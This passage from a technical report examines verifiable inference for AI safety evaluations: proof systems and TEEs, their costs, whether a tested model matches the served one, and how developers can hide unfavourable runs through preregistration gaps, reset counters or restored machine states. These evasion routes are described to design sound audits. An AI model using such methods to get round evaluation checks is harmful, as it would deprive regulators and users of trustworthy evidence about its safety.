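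Sable is unsuitable for most closed models because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 proofs are enough to leak the weights, and a developer who published a separate proof for each answer would reach that number after 20 tests with 1,000 questions each.

An open model's weights are public, so anyone with a large GPU could rerun the integer model in about two seconds per answer. Sable's proofs are therefore most useful to people without such a GPU, who can check the 4,096-token proof in 19 seconds on one CPU core and do not need the weights.

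Solberg plans to make the proofs smaller and hide the weights by adding a second proof, which would show that the verifier accepted the first. Most of the verifier's work is hashing, and he has cut it from 17.8 million hash steps to 4.2 million. In his prototype, proving that one step follows the rules takes 2.8 microseconds, so all of them would take

4.2 million × 2.8 µs ≈ 12 seconds

This is small compared with the 92.5 seconds for the original proof. But it leaves out the commitments and the rest of the verifier's calculations, and Solberg has built only parts of the second proof.

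### VerInf, Attestable and sampled proofs

The available figures for VerInf and Attestable are less detailed. According to Infobae, Anthropic's technical report gives a time of 14.3 hours for VerInf on 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick. FlashProve would need nine seconds of GPU time for the same number of tokens in a batch, or about a minute for a single request. VerInf therefore takes between 900 and 5,700 times as long as FlashProve, if the two systems ran on similar hardware.

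Attestable, a start-up unconnected with Attestable Audits, announced $20 million in funding on 11 August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company wrote that people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that it had solved the problem. Its system handles about 16,000 tokens, as many as Sable, and also hides the weights. Attestable says that this length limit and its use of whole-number arithmetic for matrix products are temporary. It calls its benchmarks early results from a single H100.

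Infobae reports that Attestable runs at 53 to 77 tokens per second, on a different model from the one Anthropic used, and that the company has not published its code. Outsiders need the code to check whether the proofs are sound as well as how fast they run, because leaving out a necessary constraint can let false results through and also make the prover faster by giving it less to prove. If independent researchers confirmed Attestable's claims, it would hide the weights, as FlashProve does, and accept longer texts than FlashProve can. Sable also accepts longer texts, but it leaks the weights.

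Song tries to reduce the overhead by proving only random parts of each answer's computation. The model can keep running in its usual floating-point format. But with the default settings, a provider could still pass after skipping just under half of the computation, or replacing just under half of the tokens, in every answer. Song chose these settings to catch a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model, since such a provider would fake nearly all of the computation.

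A safety score needs a stricter check, because a developer can turn "I can" into "I can't" by changing one token. Lowering the limit on false tokens from half the answer to a tenth increases the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by 6.6. An answer of 300 tokens could still contain 29 false ones, and Song says the system does not protect against small changes to the output. Proving is also still slow, with one proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth the size of Qwen2.5-32B, taking 450 seconds of GPU time.

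### The cost of proving 1,000 long answers

Suppose an evaluator asks Qwen2.5-32B 1,000 questions, and each question and answer together come to 4,096 tokens. At Sable's rate, the proofs take

1,000 × 92.5 s = 92,500 s ≈ 26 GPU-hours

At Solberg's price, this costs about $64. Proving the answers in groups of four would cut the time to less than 18 hours. Separate proofs would total about 141 gigabytes, and one CPU core could check them all in a little over five hours.

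A university group could afford this, and could divide the work among several GPUs because each answer has its own proof. If a language model scores the answers, proving its computation would add to the cost, because the model has to process every answer along with its scoring instructions.

### The cost for a leading closed model

Developers of leading closed models seldom publish their size. As an example, take a mixture of experts that uses 100 billion parameters per token, about six times as many as Maverick, and an evaluation with 500 million tokens. FlashProve's speed on Maverick gives a rate per parameter and token of

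1 / (111 × 16.15 × 10⁹) s ≈ 0.56 × 10⁻¹² s

or 0.56 picoseconds. If the larger model could be proved at the same rate, the evaluation would take

100 × 10⁹ × 500 × 10⁶ × 0.56 × 10⁻¹² s = 2.8 × 10⁷ s ≈ 7,800 GPU-hours

A hundred GPUs would finish the proofs in a little over three days. Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for 92.5 seconds implies a rate of about $2.50 per GPU-hour, which would put the total cost just under $20,000. An ordinary pass over the same text, without proofs, would take 83 to 108 GPU-hours.

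The calculation extrapolates from one model and assumes that proving time rises in proportion to the number of parameters used, which nobody has tested at this scale. The machines would also need more main memory. If the larger model used 4% of its parameters for each token, as Maverick does, it would have 2.5 trillion parameters in total, which would fill 1.25 terabytes even at four bits each.

The figure of 7,800 GPU-hours also does not account for the time attention takes in long texts or for FlashProve's present limit of 1,024 tokens. It applies to an evaluation made up of many short answers, such as 500 harmful prompts with 1,000 attempts at each, which would come to 500 million tokens if each attempt took 1,000. Proofs for 3,800 transcripts of 131,072 tokens each would take many more GPU-hours, although the total number of tokens is about the same. In the formula fitted to Sable's timings,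 attention at that length takes about nine times as long as the work that grows in proportion to the text. The same ratio would raise the budget to roughly 80,000 GPU-hours, or $200,000. This estimate may be too high, because attention usually takes up a smaller share of the work in larger models. No published system could currently produce these proofs.

Checking the proofs takes time too. The short version of this evaluation needs about 490,000 proofs, which would fill 9.2 terabytes if they were no larger than Maverick's. FlashProve's verifier takes 17 seconds with 24 CPU threads and 21 seconds with one, so it is much faster to check 24 proofs at once, each on its own thread, than one after another. If running 24 checks at once didn't slow each one down, a single machine would finish in about five days. Readers could also divide the proofs, since anyone can check any of them.

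### Which evaluations developers can afford to prove

Multiple-choice tests with short questions are affordable now, even for large closed models. With FlashProve, a test of 500 questions on Maverick would take 21 batches and about 77 minutes on one H100. For the model with 100 billion active parameters, the same test would take about eight hours and cost $20. The default setting also suits these tests, because the evaluator needs to check only one token per question. The developer would still have to convert its model to whole numbers and report how closely the converted version matches the original.

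The refusal test with 500 prompts has to use the more permissive setting that checks every token. It would cost the same if each prompt and answer fit within 1,024 tokens, but many realistic attacks would not fit, such as a harmful request hidden in a long document or at the end of a long conversation. A developer might therefore be able to prove its score on short, direct requests but not on the attacks that are more likely to succeed.

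For open models, Sable extends proofs to answers of several thousand tokens, which is enough for many problems in mathematics and programming. The systems with published code cannot handle closed models that reason for thousands of tokens before they answer. Evaluations of agents can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which is too long for a complete proof whether the model is open or closed.

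A regulator could reduce the GPU time needed for a large test by asking for proofs of only a random sample of the committed transcripts. Sixty proofs of 1,024 tokens would take about an hour of GPU time for the example model. They would catch cheating as often as 60 re-runs would, without giving the regulator the weights, but they would be just as likely to miss a few false answers that decide whether the model passes.

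Providers are unlikely to prove every answer they give to customers. At FlashProve's rates, a company would need at least 70 times as much GPU capacity for the proofs as it uses to read the same text. If it proved one request in a thousand, the proofs would take 7 to 9% as much GPU capacity as reading all the requests.

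## Whether the model that was tested is the model in use

A bound result applies only to the committed weights, in one number format, run with the evaluator's code and settings. Customers use a service that may add instructions, filters and other models that the test left out, and the developer may have rewritten the model to make the test provable. Infobae reports that one use Anthropic proposes for FlashProve is to let outside evaluators confirm that the model they test is the one the public gets. Comparing two hashes is often not enough to confirm this, because even an honest developer may test one version and serve another.

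### How rewriting changes a model

Sable proves the output of an integer model whose matrix products use 8-bit numbers. The proof does not involve the 16-bit original, so Solberg says anyone who deploys the system must report the integer version's accuracy. He compared the two versions on three open models, along with two 8-bit formats already in commercial use, FP8 and INT8. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, here Wikipedia articles, so higher is worse. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

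| Model | Version | Perplexity against 16-bit | Same top token as 16-bit | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16-bit | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | INT8 | +1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| | Sable's integer model | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16-bit | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | +0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | INT8 | +1.7% | 92.4% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
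| | Sable's integer model | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16-bit | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | FP8 | +0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | INT8 | −0.4% | 95.5% | 79.5% | 92.1% |
| | Sable's integer model | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B gives a different most likely next token from the original at 13.7% of positions, but its benchmark scores fall by less than 1.5 points. On the two Qwen3 models, the loss is at most 1.6 points on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K. Solberg traced about a third of the perplexity gap on Qwen2.5-32B to the 8-bit numbers that the model compares in its attention step. Using 12 bits there would raise next-token agreement from 86.3% to 88.6%, but he estimates that proving would take 30% longer for a text of 4,096 tokens and 68% longer for one of 16,384.

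FlashProve's integer model also differs from the 16-bit original. Solberg reports that the two models' top tokens differ at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another, and that FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks. They did score 192 stored replies from an ordinary floating-point system, and Ticong reports that none matched the integer model's top token at every position.

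This doesn't require a large difference between the models, because small disagreements add up over a long reply. If two versions agreed on 98% of tokens, independently at each position, a reply of 300 tokens would match throughout with probability

0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%

and a sample of 192 such replies would more likely than not contain no match. The result therefore gives no reason to suspect that anyone swapped the model. It does mean that a provider who serves the model in floating point and proves the integer version would fail an exact check on nearly every honest reply.

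In the experiment by Schnabl and colleagues, the four-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B lost more. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, against 58.9% at 16 bits, though the different text limits may explain part of the gap. Its summaries also matched reference summaries less closely, with the similarity score falling from 0.58 to 0.47. The two versions' rates of toxic answers, 2.4% and 2.6%, differed by one answer in 500. In two other runs, the compressed model gave toxic answers 2.0% and 1.7% of the time, so the test was too small to show whether compression had made it slightly more or less toxic.

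### Why a small average gap may matter for safety

Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to 1 request in 10,000, and changing the model turns 1 safe answer in 1,000 into an unsafe one. The refusal score falls by only 0.1 percentage points, but the model now gives about 11 times as many unsafe answers. A test with 500 prompts would include none of the changed answers about 60% of the time.

Average scores also hide changes that cancel out. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B failed 54 problems that the original solved and solved 31 that the original failed. The score fell by 1.7 points, but the outcome changed on 6.4% of the problems.

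A model's behaviour can change even when its score barely does. Solberg found that Qwen3-32B sometimes began its GSM8K answers by thinking aloud ("Okay, let's see...") instead of answering directly. The 16-bit version did this in 92 of 1,319 answers, the INT8 version in 324 and the integer version in 527. Yet the INT8 version scored slightly higher than the 16-bit version. Solberg gave the model worked examples without its usual chat format, so the shift might be smaller in a normal conversation. But refusals also depend partly on how an answer begins, and a model that starts by reasoning about a harmful request may give a different final response from one that declines in its first sentence.

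Solberg's measurements on MMLU suggest that an answer is most likely to change when the original model's top two answers are close in probability. For the typical question, the 16-bit Qwen3-32B assigned its top answer about 270 times the probability of the second. Rewriting typically changed this ratio by a factor of 6 to 10, which is too small to change most answers but may change one where the original ratio was only three to one.

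If refusals work the same way, rewriting would rarely change the response to a plain request for bomb-making instructions, because a well-trained model refuses it with high confidence. It could change responses to prompts that the model is about equally likely to refuse or answer. Attackers look for such prompts, so the answers most likely to differ between the tested and served versions may be the ones that matter most for misuse. Solberg's benchmarks measure prediction, knowledge and mathematics, so they cannot show how often refusals change.

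### Parts of the service outside the weights

Even if the developer serves exactly the weights it tested, the reply depends on other things. For a simple service, it can be written as

y = Q(F(W, p, x, t, s))

where x is the user's message, p is the system prompt (hidden instructions that the provider puts before the message), t is the sampling rule, s is the seed and F is the calculation that the model performs. Q is a filter that may block or replace the answer. H(W) fixes only W.

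In a personal blog post, Kind lists four guarantees that a user might want: that the provider passed on the input unchanged, that it kept the settings the user asked for, that it used the requested model, and that it returned the model's output unaltered. A weight commitment helps with the third. Song lists ways a provider could save money at the user's expense, several of which leave the weights file unchanged. The provider could drop earlier parts of a conversation, activate fewer of the model's experts, reduce its reasoning effort, or return a stored reply to a similar question.

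| Part of the service | Does H(W) fix it? | What would bind it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the format they are stored in | Yes | – |
| Precision of intermediate values, number of active experts | No | A commitment to the model's code or circuit |
| System prompt and chat formatting | No | A commitment to the template, checked for each reply |
| Sampling rule and seed | No | A committed rule and a seed the provider cannot choose |
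| Shortening of long conversations | No | A committed rule for what to drop |
| Filters on requests and answers | No | A commitment to each filter and evidence that it ran |
| Routing between models | No | Evidence with each reply of which model wrote it |
| Updates | Only by giving new weights a new hash | A new evaluation, or evidence that the versions behave alike |

A TEE can cover most of these at once if its attestation includes the configuration files as well as the program. In a proof system, the designer has to add each part to the statement being proved, as Song does with the hidden prompts and the sampling rule. Some services insert details such as the current date into the prompt, so a hash of the finished prompt would change whenever those details did. The commitment therefore has to fix the template and the rule for filling it in.

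Filters are often models themselves. Song leaves external classifiers out of the present version and suggests giving them separate commitments. Suppose the model alone refuses 490 of 500 harmful prompts and a filter blocks 6 of the 10 harmful answers, so the complete service scores 99.2%. If the developer publishes this score but turns the filter off for business customers, those customers get harmful answers 2.5 times as often as the score implies, even though a proof that they are using the tested weights would be correct.

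Routing can have a similar effect. A provider might send easy requests to a small model to save money. If the small model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and handles a fifth of them, the combined refusal rate is

0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 90% = 96.4%

An evaluator could test both models and the router, but the combined figure would still depend on how many harmful requests go to each model, which may change with load. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring every model behind the router to pass the evaluation separately.

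Handling updates is as much a policy problem as a cryptographic one. A provider may edit its system prompt every few days, and each edit breaks the match with the committed version. If every edit required a full evaluation, the provider would be slow to fix dangerous mistakes. A regulator could allow some edits without a new test but would have to specify which ones, and even a short edit can change what a model refuses.

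### Serving the version that was tested

A developer can avoid the mismatch that rewriting creates by serving the exact function it tested. To measure how this would affect speed, Solberg wrote a serving program that computes Sable's integer model bit for bit. With one request at a time, it produced 27.5 tokens per second for Qwen2.5-32B, slightly more than an FP8 version in SGLang. With 32 requests at a time, it generated text at 79% of the FP8 version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. Overall, its throughput was 42% lower than that of the FP8 version but 9% higher than that of the 16-bit version, which ran short of memory.

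A provider that now serves in FP8 would therefore need more hardware and give customers a slightly less accurate model. It might accept this for a public agency or a hospital but not for its whole business.

Song argues for committing to the model that already runs. Besides their overhead, he objects to integer models because an honest provider has no valid proof to give when the floating-point service and the integer model disagree, and each failure reveals a little about the hidden calculation. His system checks every sampled operation separately and allows for the rounding error it could produce. This method can distinguish ordinary rounding from heavy compression. On five models, it wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic. Reducing the precision of all the matrix products put 68% of the computation outside the permitted error, above the default limit of 50%.

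### Evidence for live replies

The other way to close the gap is to check the service's replies. The design by Schnabl and colleagues attaches an attestation to every reply, which requires serving every user from a TEE. A provider that used proofs would probably supply them for only a sample of replies. The fingerprints developed by Ong and colleagues are small enough to store for every reply, but only someone with the weights can check them.

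*Maverick* (2026), a system unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, lets the user's computer check the server's calculations while the reply arrives. The server does no work beyond generating the reply. The user's computer has to run part of the model, so the method suits open models better than closed ones.

Sampling works only if the provider cannot tell in advance which replies someone will check. If users had to request a proof along with their question, the provider could use the tested model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. The provider should therefore have to answer before anyone requests a proof. Refusing to supply a proof must count as a failed check, or the provider could blame technical trouble whenever it had used the wrong model. Song's design uses a public log of outages to account for real faults, and aims for fewer than one failed proof in a million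 honest replies.

A provider could generate a reply with a cheap model and then run the tested model over it to make the proof. Song does not consider this cheating as long as every token follows the committed sampling rule. Under greedy decoding, it hardly matters for safety which model generated the reply, since the user receives the same words that the tested model would have produced.

Verifiable inference can also protect a developer's models from insiders and from tampering after deployment, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI. If an intruder replaced the weights on a server, the next proofs would fail, even if the replies looked normal.

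### What one checked reply shows

Suppose a public register lists a commitment to a model beside its score of 490 out of 500. A user asks a service whether two medicines are safe to take together, receives a 300-token reply and asks for a proof. She takes the commitment from the register because, as Ticong notes, she couldn't independently identify the model if the commitment came only from the provider. Her software checks the proof against the commitment, her question and the reply.

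She also has to confirm that the proof covers all 300 tokens, since FlashProve checks only one by default. If the provider added hidden instructions, she does not have the model's full input, and the proof must cover the hidden text without revealing it. With FlashProve, the provider also has to make a new commitment after about 16 million proved requests, and the register would then need evidence that it contains the same weights as the old one.

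If an exact check passes, the tested model gives this reply to this input. If the provider used FlashProve's more permissive setting, a pass means only that the tokens stayed within the chosen limits. Ticong points out that this does not establish how the text was generated. Neither kind of pass shows whether the medical advice is correct.

The check says very little about replies to other people. A provider that used the tested model for only half its replies would pass a single random check half the time. If 300 users each checked a randomly chosen reply and all the checks passed, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the provider had substituted fewer than 1% of replies, because

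0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A service that answers 10 million requests a day could still substitute nearly 100,000 replies. The users would also have to be a representative sample, because if they all lived in one country, the provider could be serving a different model everywhere else.

A failed check can reveal more than a pass, since one instance is enough to expose a cheat. But *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post about verifying treaties, points out that a checker cannot tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. Given the result with 192 replies, a single failed match between a floating-point reply and an integer model should not count as cheating, though it could if the provider had promised to serve the integer model itself.

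### Whether approximate equivalence is enough

Schnabl and colleagues say their preparation step lets a developer serve the full model while convincing others that the audit of the compressed one is "a valid approximation". The step proves where the compressed model came from. If a model is open, anyone who has it can confirm the origin of Sable's integer version by repeating Solberg's conversion, which is a fixed program. But a model's origin does not show how it behaves, and the compressed model did clearly worse in the MMLU test.

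The best argument for accepting an approximation is that ordinary services can also give different replies to the same prompt, as Thinking Machines found, and many sample at random on purpose. A refusal rate therefore already describes a range of possible replies, and a regulator who accepts this variation has little reason to insist on identical tokens. The FP8 versions scored only slightly lower on MMLU and GSM8K, which supports this view.

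Solberg takes a stricter position on what a proof should establish, writing that approximate checks of a floating-point computation "answer a different question" from the one an exact proof answers. For a safety claim, this view is strongest where a single answer could do great harm, because an average rate offers little reassurance if the served version gives instructions for a nerve agent that the tested version refused to give.

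Both sides could learn more from a direct comparison. An evaluator would run the tested and served versions on the same n harmful prompts and count the prompts that only the served version answers (b) and those that only the tested version answers (c). The difference in their failure rates is

(b − c) / n

If b and c were both 12 in a test of 500 prompts, the two versions would have the same score but disagree on 24 prompts. A regulator concerned with the overall rate of harm would look at b − c, and one concerned with the most dangerous requests would look at b alone.

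Random variation could produce some disagreements even if the versions don't really differ. The evaluator should therefore repeat each prompt several times and compare the tested version with itself on another machine. If the results from the two machines differed on 12 prompts in each direction, the 24 disagreements above would not be evidence that rewriting had changed the model.

The regulator would have to set the largest acceptable increase in the failure rate before seeing the results. When a test of n independent prompts finds no new failures, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3/n. A test of 500 prompts could therefore rule out an increase of more than 0.6 percentage points. Ruling out an increase of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 prompts, which is practical for automated tests but not if people have to judge every answer.

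The choice of prompts matters as much as their number, because a comparison on plain requests could miss most of the effect if the effect is concentrated where the model is nearly undecided between answering and refusing. The evaluator could find such prompts by measuring how close the tested model comes to answering. It could also search for attacks that work on the served version and try them on the tested one. Both versions would have to run with the service's real system prompt and filters. If attacks found this way usually worked on both versions and the new failures stayed below the agreed limit, an audit of one version would be reasonable evidence about the other. If many worked only on the served version, the developer would have to test that version directly or serve the one it had tested.

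## Whether unfavourable runs can be hidden

A developer can serve exactly the version it tested and still mislead its customers by testing that version 20 times and publishing only the best score. An attestation or a proof shows that a run happened and gave the stated result, but not how many other runs there were. Stronger proofs of each run do not prevent this selective reporting, because the published score is genuine.

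### The best of 20 runs

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful prompts on average, and a developer tests it on 200 of them. Chance alone moves the score from run to run, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent results lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 20 runs averages

80% + 1.87 × 2.8 points ≈ 85%

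If a regulator requires 85%, this model has about a 4% chance of passing in a single run. Over 20 runs, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.957²⁰ ≈ 0.6

and the developer can publish that run with a valid proof and the correct hashes of W, C and D.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, as they would be with 200 new prompts each time. The score usually varies less when the same prompts are reused. If the model always refuses 140 of the 200, never refuses 20 and refuses the other 40 half the time, the average is still 80%, but only the results for those 40 vary. The standard error falls to 1.6 points, and the best of 20 runs averages about 83%.

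Repeating a test does no harm in itself. If the developer published all 20 independent runs, readers could average them and get a score with a standard error of only 0.6 points.

### Other ways to get a second chance

The easiest way to get a different result is to rerun the evaluation with a new seed. *Reading Between the Citations* (2026) repeated one comparison three times and got p-values of 0.070, 0.022 and 0.180, where a value below 0.05 is conventionally taken as evidence of a real difference. The main text uses the second run, which agreed best with the other two, but the appendix gives all three. A reader who saw only the 0.022 would have thought the evidence stronger than it was. Greedy decoding needs no seed, but a developer could still try different machines until rounding differences produced a favourable result.

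Prompt wording can affect results as much as chance variation between runs. Nayan and colleagues measured a drop in refusals for hypothetical requests that was slightly larger than the gain from picking the best of 20 runs.

The developer can also choose which questions to report. If a model refuses 90% of prompts in eight categories of harm and 40% in two others of the same size, its overall score is 80%. Leaving out the two weak categories raises it to 90%.

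A developer who can stop a test whenever the score looks good has another way to get a favourable result. After 20 prompts, the model in the first example has a 41% chance of having refused at least 17 (85%). The developer can end the test there if it has, or continue and check again later if it hasn't.

The remaining choice is which version of the model to submit, and the best evidence about that comes from a public leaderboard.

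### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

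"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some providers could privately test several variants on Chatbot Arena and publish only one score. Between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and 16 more on a separate vision leaderboard. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard. The paper found no private variants from academic laboratories.

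The paper estimates the advantage by simulating a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. Testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. This is inconsistent with the paper's summary of the same section, which gives about 100 points for only 10 variants.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports trying this on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

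LMArena, the company behind the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual rating scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins just under 52% of contests, and one with a 50-point lead 57%.

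LMArena also pointed out, correctly, that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, but a provider that keeps the best of several scores is exploiting that noise. LMArena's argument about new votes is stronger. People keep voting after a model's release, and these votes played no part in choosing the variant, so the advantage from a lucky start fades. A fixed set of 200 safety prompts gets no new data, so the advantage from a lucky score lasts until someone writes more prompts.

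Arena said that it published a score only for the model the provider released. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, replied that vendors could still pick the best of dozens of models and quietly withdraw the rest. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows this. Providers can test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete. Arena treats the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, it completes the test and publishes the score.

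Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks in Llama 4's published results, and that the results "were fudged a little bit". Binding would have exposed this, because the scores would have carried different values of H(W). But it would not expose a developer who tried 27 variants and used the best one for every benchmark.

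### Correcting for runs that nobody can see

Readers could in principle discount a score for the number of attempts behind it, but only if they knew that number and how similar the attempts were. Variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so reporting the best of 27 variants inflates a score less than reporting the best of 27 independent attempts. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 variants were equivalent to 5 to 19 independent attempts in the cases they considered.

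Since the true number is hidden, Yang and Chen estimate how many secret variants a published lead could withstand and still be statistically convincing. They applied this method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models. Under moderate assumptions about similarity, the top model's lead in the first version could withstand 13 to 17 variants but not 27. Of 394 leads over the next-ranked model, 391 lacked statistical support even if the provider had tested only one model. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask providers how many candidates they tried, but warn that the answers would still need to be verified.

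Correcting a top score for luck is easier when all the results are public. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that luck inflates the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified the estimate is 0.9 points, more than the median improvement of 0.8 points by which new leaders raised the record in 2025. The method repeatedly draws random samples of the tasks and ranks all the models on each sample. It therefore needs the winner's answers and also the losing models' answers, which selective reporting removes.

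### Preregistration as a protocol

Preregistration means publishing an evaluation's plan before running the evaluation. Medical researchers and psychologists use it to stop themselves and others from changing the analysis to suit the data. For an AI evaluation, the developer and the evaluator would commit to W, C and D, state the number of runs and the pass mark, and enter this plan in a timestamped public log. They would take the seed from a public source of randomness that produces its value only after the plan is logged. After the runs, they would publish every outcome.

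| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Commit to W | Choosing the best variant after seeing the scores |
| Commit to C, including the scorer and the type of machine | Rewording prompts, changing the scoring rule or picking favourable hardware |
| Commit to D | Leaving out hard questions |
| Fix the number of runs and their length | Trying again after a bad run, or stopping during a good one |
| Fix the pass mark | Lowering the standard to fit the result |
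| Draw the seed afterwards | Trying many seeds and registering the best |
| Publish every outcome, including aborted runs | Withholding bad runs or passing them off as crashes |

For the seed, *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) cites a method from the US standards agency NIST, which runs a randomness beacon. The computer scientist Ron Rivest has suggested the same beacon as an alternative to dice in election audits. Adapted to an evaluation with several runs, the method gives run i the seed

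sᵢ = H(P ‖ B ‖ i)

where P is the registered plan, B is the first beacon value after registration, and ‖ means that the three are joined end to end. Anyone can recompute the seeds later. The developer cannot predict them, because B does not exist when it registers P.

The NIST beacon publishes 512 random bits a minute, according to *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025). A government that distrusts NIST, an American agency, could combine the beacon's value with values from other beacons, and the result is random as long as one source is honest. The sources should commit to their values beforehand, because otherwise the last to publish could choose a value that steers the result. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) suggests using a designated lottery, whose draw would also select the test inputs. By its standard, the draw is good enough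 if no participant has a feasible and worthwhile way to influence it. A lottery might therefore suit a consumer product better than it would suit a treaty between rival states.

Drawing the seed later does not stop a developer from registering 20 plans that differ only by a comma. Each plan has a different hash and so gets different seeds, and the developer could publish only the most favourable result. Readers therefore need to see every registration and count any without a result as a failure. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) does something similar for its own experiments, counting any registered rule without a recorded verdict as a defect.

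The plan also has to cover crashes, because a developer who sees a run going badly could switch off the machine and blame a fault. The plan could require that the run resume from the last recorded answer with the same seeds, or that every missing answer count as a failure.

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a set of experiments on Claude Opus 5, shows that much of this is practical. The experimenters sent each request once, without automatic retries, and saved the reply or a record of the connection error. In two of the three studies, they committed to the seeds beforehand and revealed them afterwards. One check still failed because Windows line endings differed from those in the stored files, which changed the hashes. A regulator would need a way to tell such accidents from tampering.

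### Rehearsals before registration

A registered plan shows what the developer promised and when, but not what it had already tried. The developer could run the test 20 times in private and register only the best variant.

How much it gains depends on why that variant did well. If the variant was lucky with its seeds, the new seeds from the beacon remove the advantage, and a model with a true rate of 80% averages 80% again. If the variant suited those 200 prompts, the advantage remains as long as the official test uses the same ones. Xu and colleagues measured this effect by choosing the leading model on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. Before correction, the leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average.

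The order of the commitments matters for the same reason. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a certification procedure in which the provider sees the audit data before committing to a model, so it could choose the variant that does best on that data. Writing or drawing the prompts after the developer commits to W prevents this.

Researchers who test other companies' models can rehearse an experiment on a model before they register anything. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the experiment and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. In one of the paper's tests, models had to say whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the right answer was always no. The researchers looked for combinations of prompts and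 settings that labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. When a combination produced this false result on one model, it did not do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases. The figure was 72.7% in a second test, about calories in food diaries.

They then registered their own experiment in March 2026. Of seven combinations that had produced a false result on the previous model, only one did so again on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model to appear. The method therefore makes rehearsal much less useful, but rehearsal can still work.

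### Making runs countable

To enforce a limit on runs, someone other than the developer has to be able to count them. One way is to control access to the questions. The evaluator encrypts D and keeps the key. For each registered run, it checks the attestation of a new TEE and sends the key to that TEE alone, and the program inside includes the run's number in the signed result:

A = Sign(m, H(W), H(C, D), i, R)

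If the evaluator has released three keys but the log contains only two results, a run is missing. The evaluator should log each key release before the run starts, because a count of finished runs would omit any that the developer stopped.

This works only while the developer has no other copy of D. If the benchmark is public or has leaked, or if questions were stolen from a TEE through one of the memory attacks, the developer can run the test on ordinary machines as often as it likes while the evaluator's count stays at one. Using new prompts for every registered evaluation reduces this problem, as it does for contamination.

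A developer who controls the machine could also save the virtual machine's state just after the key arrives, let the run finish, and then restore that state to repeat the run. Fixing the seeds in advance helps here too, because if the weights, prompts, seeds and order of arithmetic are all fixed, the second run gives the same answers as the first.

The other approach is a counter that the TEE increases at the start of every run and signs with the result. A reader who sees runs 1, 2 and 4 knows that someone has withheld run 3. The counter must survive a restart, but some TEEs, such as Nitro Enclaves, have no permanent storage. If the host stores the counter instead, a dishonest host can restore an old copy. Even while the counter is in memory, an attack like DDRop, which drops chosen writes, might leave it at its old value.

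Some chips have counters that can only go up, but a developer could reset the machine, if the chip allows it, or start a second machine whose counter is at zero. Keeping the count in an outside log is therefore safer. The program would not start without a signed receipt from the log giving the next number.

The log should also count all of a developer's runs on a given test together. If it kept a separate count for each H(W), the developer could change one unimportant bit of the weights, get a new hash and restart the count at one. Even with a combined count, a company might still register some runs through a subsidiary.

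Even if the count of runs is correct, a host that can read a bad score on its way to the log can block it. The threat model of Schnabl and colleagues excludes attackers who only block messages. Logging each run when it starts would reveal that a score is missing. The TEE could also encrypt the score so that only the log's operator can read it. The host would then have to decide whether to block the score without knowing what it was.

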